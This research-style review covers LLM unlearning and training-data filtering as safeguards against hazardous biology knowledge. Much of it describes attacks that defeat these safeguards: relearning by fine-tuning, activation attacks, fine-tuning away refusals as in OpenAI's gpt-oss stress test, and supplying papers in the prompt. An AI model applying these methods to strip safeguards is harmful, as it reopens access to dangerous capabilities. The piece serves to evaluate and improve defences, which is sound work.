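### Telling hidden knowledge from new knowledge

Fast relearning suggests that unlearning hid the knowledge, but judging what counts as fast requires a comparison with a model that lacks it. Without that comparison, if accuracy returns after 500 training steps, the training may have uncovered old knowledge or taught it again. Probes can also mislead. They detect little of the knowledge in the activations of RMU models, yet people have still jailbroken these models. Lynch and colleagues recovered some of Llama 2's Harry Potter knowledge after unlearning by changing the format of the questions, but a model that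 passes such tests may still fail others.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way around the problem. They start from a strict definition. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if and only if

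$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

meaning that the weights carry no information about which answer is true. If history had gone the other way, the weights would look no different. Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that are independent, so that learning some gives no help in guessing the others. One collection pairs twentieth-century events with their years.
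2. Split the facts at random into a large set $T$ and a small set $V$.
3. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
4. Retrain the model on $T$ alone.
5. Test it on $V$.

The retraining can't teach the model the facts in $V$, because the retraining data doesn't include them. It can only undo whatever was stopping the model from giving answers of that kind. So if accuracy on $V$ goes up, the facts were still in the weights.

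Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They unlearned the facts as plain text and tested them as multiple-choice questions, so that a method couldn't succeed by impairing the model on only one format. They calculated a recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method, as long as performance on the retain set had fallen by no more than 5 percent.

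The recovery rate slightly exaggerates the failure of unlearning because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scores 60 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent means a score of about 53 percent. Guessing alone would score 25 percent, so about four-fifths of the real knowledge has returned. Retraining still brought back most of the years when Deeb and Roger let RMU damage the model until its accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 percent, so the need to protect other abilities does not explain the failure.

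The one exception involved invented people whose random birth years Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate for these facts was below 35 percent, not far above chance. RMU still only hid them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which would fit the thin wrapper that Jain and colleagues found. If so, researchers who teach a model fictional facts and then unlearn them will overestimate how well their methods remove knowledge.

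To check whether the test could miss knowledge that is still there, Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, so the knowledge had to be intact. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 percent, while accuracy on other people's stayed at 82 percent. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83 percent. Deeb and Roger concede that a method could pass the test by hiding each fact in a different part of the network. The test also covers only facts. A skill such as programming is hard to divide into independent pieces, so the third kind of capability on Casper's list remains untested.

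In the post accompanying the paper, Roger judged that current unlearning techniques are much closer to refusal training than to removing information. That seems right for the methods tested in the paper and for knowledge from pretraining.

### Forgotten images that come back

Retraining without the forget set would provide the missing comparison, but this is too expensive for large language models. It is affordable for small image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify photographs, then tried to make them forget some unusual photographs of airplanes. Triantafillou, one of the team, later proposed terms under which this task counts as untraining, so it has an exact standard for success, which is a network retrained without those photographs.

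After unlearning, the networks classified about 50 percent of the forgotten airplane photographs correctly. A network retrained from scratch without those photographs did equally well, because training on other airplanes let it recognize some of them. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned all the networks on only the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten photographs. Many of the unlearned networks rose to nearly 100 percent accuracy on the forgotten photographs, while the retrained network stayed at 50. The photographs still influenced those unlearned networks, even though their accuracy had matched the retrained network's before fine-tuning. The problem disappeared when the forgotten airplanes were typical, because a network can classify typical airplanes without having trained on those photographs.

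Two measurements of the weights predict which networks will relearn. The simpler is the distance $\lVert \theta_u - \theta_0 \rVert_2$ between the unlearned weights $\theta_u$ and the original weights $\theta_0$. Networks that had moved further resisted better. The other, linear mode connectivity, concerns the networks on the straight line between the two,

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_u, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

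If performance stays good all along the straight line between the unlearned network's weights and the original's, no barrier separates the two networks, and fine-tuning can move the weights back toward the original. Siddiqui and colleagues built methods that push the weights far from the original, and these resisted relearning much better than older methods. Adding TAR to an unlearned network gave no extra resistance.

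This casts doubt on a common precaution, the optional third term in Xu and colleagues' general loss, which penalizes a model for moving away from its original weights. The penalty should protect the model's other abilities, but if the image results carry over, it also makes the unlearned material easier to recover. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) instead repeatedly blends a model's weights with freshly randomized ones. Enough rounds would erase everything the model had learned, so the weights have to move far enough to remove the target material without destroying the model's other abilities. Results from small classifiers give little idea of how hard that is for a language model, whose knowledge is much more entangled.

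### How long safeguards last

Developers report that their defenses survive thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while in outside tests defenses survive several hundred. The gap is real but smaller than it looks, because Casper and colleagues' 2026 review of safeguards for open-weight models gives the developers' figures in training examples, and one step usually covers many examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claimed in its 2024 abstract that its defense, TAR, survived thousands of steps, but the version published at a conference in 2025 claims hundreds.

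Deeb and Roger got a similar result with RepNoise, a method that fills a model's harmful representations with noise to resist fine-tuning. After searching thoroughly for an effective way to retrain, they recovered as much from the protected model as from the original. Durability also depends on what the new training contains. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that methods related to gradient ascent generally hold up better against retraining on the forgotten subject, while methods related to RMU generally hold up better against fine-tuning on something unrelated. A developer who releases a model's weights has to expect both kinds of training.

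Casper and colleagues leave open whether methods applied after pretraining can ever deeply remove some kinds of knowledge. They point out that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so even the resistance reported in the optimistic papers is a modest obstacle.

### More selective methods

The most promising reply so far comes from work on where in a model's activations unlearning acts. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured the directions along which activations vary as a model reads the forget set. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, followed by a long tail of minor ones. Gradient ascent mainly changed the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of those changes. In a simplified mathematical model, the share that relearning reverses along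 direction $k$ is roughly

$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T_r),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T_r$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to restore.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They combined it with an earlier technique, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which removes dominant directions from each weight update. CIR makes unlearning more selective because the dominant directions are mostly shared across many texts, and changing them disturbs much more than the targeted knowledge.

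Xiao and colleagues ran Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows their results on WMDP's cybersecurity questions when the basic method was one related to circuit breaking.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| Basic method | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| With MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
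| With both | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

With both techniques, relearning recovered less than 6 points and the model kept almost all its general knowledge. No method in Che and colleagues' comparison came close to achieving both. But most of the improvement came from CIR. MCU alone reduced the recovery by less than 4 points, which is surprising if minor directions are as hard to restore as the theory implies. The gains also depend on the basic unlearning method. When it was RMU, accuracy still returned to 43 percent with both techniques, and on biology questions, adding CIR to RMU lowered accuracy after relearning only from 49.8 to 47.6 percent.

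The developers ran these tests themselves, on a model of one size and with one kind of attack, and earlier defenses did much better in their developers' tests than in later ones. Retraining on some facts exposes others when the same mechanism hides them all, but Deeb and Roger warned that this test may fail when a method hides each fact separately. MCU is designed to avoid the directions that different texts share, so a low score after relearning may mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model now hides each fact separately.

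## Models that never learn, or forget, what they do not need

A model has no hidden knowledge of material it was never trained on. In 2023 Casper wrote that AI safety would be essentially solved if developers knew a model had never been trained on anything that could teach it something unsafe. He saw two obstacles. A model can probably learn harmful things from data that looks harmless, because so much knowledge has both good and bad uses. And a model trained only on strictly curated data might not be capable enough for the jobs people want done.

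### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data curation at a larger scale than earlier open studies, which had used models with fewer than 2 billion weights. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included extra scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of instruction-following.

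O'Brien and colleagues targeted the knowledge behind WMDP's biology questions. Casper's post had classed data curation as passive scoping, but their filter is active scoping because it removes a named subject from ordinary text. It does not protect against dangers outside that subject.

To build the filter, the researchers used a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the unwanted subject, then narrowed the list to 6,178 terms with further checks. The list flagged any document containing two or more of these terms, which amounted to 8.4 percent of the web documents and 9.4 percent of the documents in the last phase of training. In tests it caught 98 percent of the documents it should have caught, but roughly half of those it flagged were harmless. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones, which cut the share removed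 in the last phase to 5 percent. Even with both stages applied to all the data, filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

O'Brien and colleagues compared two filters. The strong one used only the keyword list and removed everything it flagged. The weak one filtered the web pages the same way but added the classifier in the last phase.

O'Brien and colleagues had to fix WMDP's biology test before measuring their results. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the questions right. Three other language models, shown only the answer options, all chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405. They also made a second version of the test in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. Guessing scores 25 percent on both versions.

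| Training data | Multiple choice, repaired | Answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When the filtered models rated each answer separately, they did about as well as chance. At this scale, the harmless text left in the training data doesn't seem to have taught them these facts. Their multiple-choice scores stayed 9 or 10 points above chance, which could reflect leftover knowledge or test-taking shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether filtering had merely made the models unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. They further trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 100,000 documents of such questions. Both gained about 2 points, so the gap between them remained.

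Casper's second obstacle was also minor, since general knowledge scores fell by less than 2 points. But these were weak models. Even the unfiltered one got only 53 percent on the full WMDP biology test, compared with 72 percent for a similarly sized version of Llama 3.1, which had trained on far more text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that removing so much data could affect models in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

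The flaw in WMDP also changes how to interpret the earlier unlearning results. The filtered models scored 40 and 41 percent on the unrepaired test, so a model that knows little about the subject but is good at spotting plausible answers should score well above 25 percent. Several of the unlearned models in Che and colleagues' comparison scored 25 or 26 percent. Unlearning seems to have disrupted how these models handle biology questions more than it removed their knowledge, which would fit how quickly fine-tuning reversed the effect.

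### Retraining a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach their filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on WMDP's collection of 24,453 relevant papers. The training made two passes through the collection, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They knew of no earlier attack on a comparable defense that had used as many steps or as many different examples. The filtered models resisted this training better than models protected by circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training.

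An attack on the filtered models' activations was the exception. It was surprisingly effective at raising their multiple-choice scores, but it did not work when the models rated each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it had made the models better at guessing.

Filtering and circuit breaking differed most clearly under harmless fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. General encyclopedia text is unlikely to teach a model much virology, so the circuit-broken models must have had the knowledge already, while the filtered models had none for the training to uncover. The reasoning is the same as in Deeb and Roger's test, with a model that never learned the facts as the comparison.

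Ten thousand steps is still not much of an obstacle. The attack took 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, while training one of the models took about 15,600 GPU-hours.

O'Brien and colleagues place more hope in the difficulty of collecting good training material, citing the $200,000 spent on making WMDP. This argument seems weaker than it sounds, because the papers in the attack came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, and the $200,000 also paid for test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. But dangerous instructions may be much harder to collect than the papers that stood in for them. O'Brien and colleagues say the relationship between the effort of building such a dataset and the damage it does is not well understood.

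O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models falsehoods instead of just keeping them ignorant, much as Roger had suggested. They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, rewrite the papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a layperson wouldn't notice, and the other replaced the dangerous content with garbled high-school cell biology. They mixed these texts into the last phase of training. The false texts slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions, but often raised the models' scores on other measures. Since false biology can't teach true facts, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. They also think that rewriting each paper separately produced no coherent set of false beliefs. A similar technique had worked in an earlier, small trial at Anthropic, so the idea may still succeed with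 more carefully designed texts.

### Information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information given in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on the forbidden subject, largely prevented this and made the filtered models more resistant to prompts containing example questions and answers. But every defense failed when an attacker first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

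That combination is realistic. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used a version of it on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before release. Assuming an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it on biology problems with access to a web browser. Refusals fell to nearly zero. On four external biology tests, the resulting model did about as well on average as o3, OpenAI's stronger closed model, though it still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

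The seriousness of the gap depends on what the model adds to the text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote their questions to be trivial for a layperson with the abstract, so the test measures whether a model can look up an answer. It doesn't measure whether the model can use supplied papers to do new work, which Casper's fifth criterion forbids. O'Brien and colleagues add that if dangerous information is easy to find, a person could read it without the model's help.

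However, Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for answers in their field better than laypeople do, and the same may hold for models. If so, a model that lacks knowledge of a field would be a worse research assistant in that field, even with access to a library. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

For a closed model, the ability to use supplied information can even be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. The company then wouldn't need to make the separate variants that Roger proposed. This wouldn't restrict open-weight models, because anyone can supply them with such a database.

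### Where filtering works

Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. In 2025 Maini and colleagues, and separately Li and colleagues, trained models on data from which they had removed toxic and other harmful text. After ordinary safety training, these models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked one of Maini's filtered models, which had 1.7 billion parameters. It was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than its unfiltered counterpart, and much more vulnerable to prompts full of examples of bad behavior.

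Both teams speculated that a model has to understand harmful behavior to avoid it. This is MiguelDev's argument about the rabbit among predators, with better evidence. O'Brien and colleagues accept the argument for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply, which require no precise knowledge. They suspect it does not apply to scientific facts, which are precise and come from a small part of the training data. A model can learn to be rude from a few examples in a prompt, but it can't learn the properties of a virus that the examples don't mention.

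In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues also distinguished entire technical domains, where the effects of filtering seem to last, from niche scientific topics, where they don't. A 2025 study by Anthropic researchers is consistent with the finding about entire domains, since filtering significantly reduced what their model knew about subjects related to biological weapons.

OpenAI's gpt-oss looks like a counterexample. The company filtered hazardous biology out of the model's training data with tools it had built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model trained without the same cuts. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did as well on biology as expected from its general ability. They concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins".

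But the difference they describe between the two models is a halved dataset, and halving a dataset doesn't remove a subject from it. A model trained on half the papers about a virus will still be exposed to most of the important facts, often several times. The result is evidence against diluting biology, but it provides little evidence about the kind of filter used in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI did not publish how much its hazard filter removed, so outsiders can't tell whether that filter achieved anything. Casper and colleagues make the same complaint about developers' reports generally.

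The evidence on niche topics comes from biological models, which train on DNA or protein sequences. Filtering the training data has been the usual safeguard, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). For example, the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wei and colleagues, on filtering by species, as a case where leaving out such data did not protect durably.

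A likely explanation is that related organisms share much of their biology, so the remaining sequences teach the model most of what it needs. If so, whether filtering works may depend less on the size of the removed subject than on how much of it a model can work out from related material. The subject that O'Brien and colleagues removed was also only a part of biology, but their keyword list produced many false positives and so removed much of the surrounding material too, which may have helped.

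So Casper's distinction between knowledge and tendencies has reasonable support, mostly from small models, while the one between broad and narrow subjects has very little. Neither lets us predict what will happen where dangerous and useful skills overlap almost completely, as in attacking and defending computer systems. Even with filtering, a model might also reason its way to what it was never taught, a possibility Barez and colleagues raised. Casper and colleagues point to research in which language models inferred general facts from scattered hints in their training data. They don't know whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering.

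### Finer filters and removable parts

Removing whole documents is a crude way to filter training data, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents and a developer must either lose the good text or keep the bad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists cost, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality among the difficulties. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, instead filters individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document. This bears on Casper's first obstacle, since early language models sometimes showed knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data, and stray passages in unrelated documents are one way that can happen.

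Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering set back larger models' learning of the unwanted subject more than smaller models'. Undoing the effect of filtering took orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing other safeguards. These results are encouraging for large models, though the best current ones are far bigger than any tested.

Another approach keeps the dangerous text in the training data but trains the model to store what it learns from that text in one part of the network, which the developer can then delete. A single training run yields two models, a complete one for trusted users and one without the dangerous knowledge. The developer would get Roger's variants without having to remove knowledge that has already spread through the network. The approach's success depends on how well training confines the knowledge, and the natural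 test is a fine-tuning attack on the reduced model.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning. They trained models on filtered text and, at intervals during pretraining, used gradient ascent to suppress medical knowledge. They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers a model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model with 1 billion weights trained using both methods needed more than 20 times as much text as one trained with filtering alone.

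This result goes beyond the removal that Casper's agenda requires, because relearning the knowledge was far harder than learning it at first. It is also surprising, since gradient ascent on a finished model is among the easiest methods to reverse, so the timing seems to make the difference. Larger models also had a better trade-off between resistance to fine-tuning and damage to other knowledge. However, medicine is a broad target, and a developer would want to suppress a much narrower subject while keeping the surrounding medical knowledge.

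### Forgetting by copying

Training from scratch is expensive, and a developer who already has a finished model may want to scope that one instead. The post suggested distillation, among other methods, because a network trained to copy another only on the wanted tasks should tend to lose the other abilities.

UNDO, a method that Bruce Lee and colleagues proposed in 2025, builds on this idea in three steps. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, which need only suppress the unwanted knowledge. The developer then adds random noise to a copy of the model's weights, damaging everything the copy knows. Finally, the developer trains the damaged copy to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Those outputs no longer show the unwanted knowledge, so the copy recovers its other abilities without relearning that knowledge. Adding more noise should remove more of the suppressed knowledge,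 but it also makes the last step longer and more expensive.

According to Rathi and Radford's summary of earlier work, distilling an unlearned model into a completely fresh network, instead of the damaged copy, can match a model trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues describe Lee's experiments as a proof of concept, because the models had at most 500 million weights and the fine-tuning attacks lasted at most 500 steps. Distillation also can't be better than the unlearning it starts from, because the copy will learn any of the knowledge still visible in the unlearned model's outputs.

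UNDO still requires the developer to name what the model should lose. With Exclusive Unlearning, a method from 2026, the developer specifies only what the model should keep, and training is meant to make it forget the rest. This is the closest of these methods to passive scoping as Casper described it. The model may also lose any useful ability the developer forgot to mention. That may be acceptable for a model with one job, such as answering questions about medical records. For a general assistant, listing everything to keep would be nearly as hard as listing every danger.

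Several of the post's passive ideas have had much less attention. When Casper and his colleagues listed the main approaches to tamper-resistant unlearning in 2026, they included pruning but not plastic learning, which reverses techniques for preventing forgetting. Pruning still lacks a thorough comparison with the other approaches. The simplest version of data curation, training a capable language model only on text approved for its job, remains largely untried, because the major filtering experiments all started with the open web and removed text from it.
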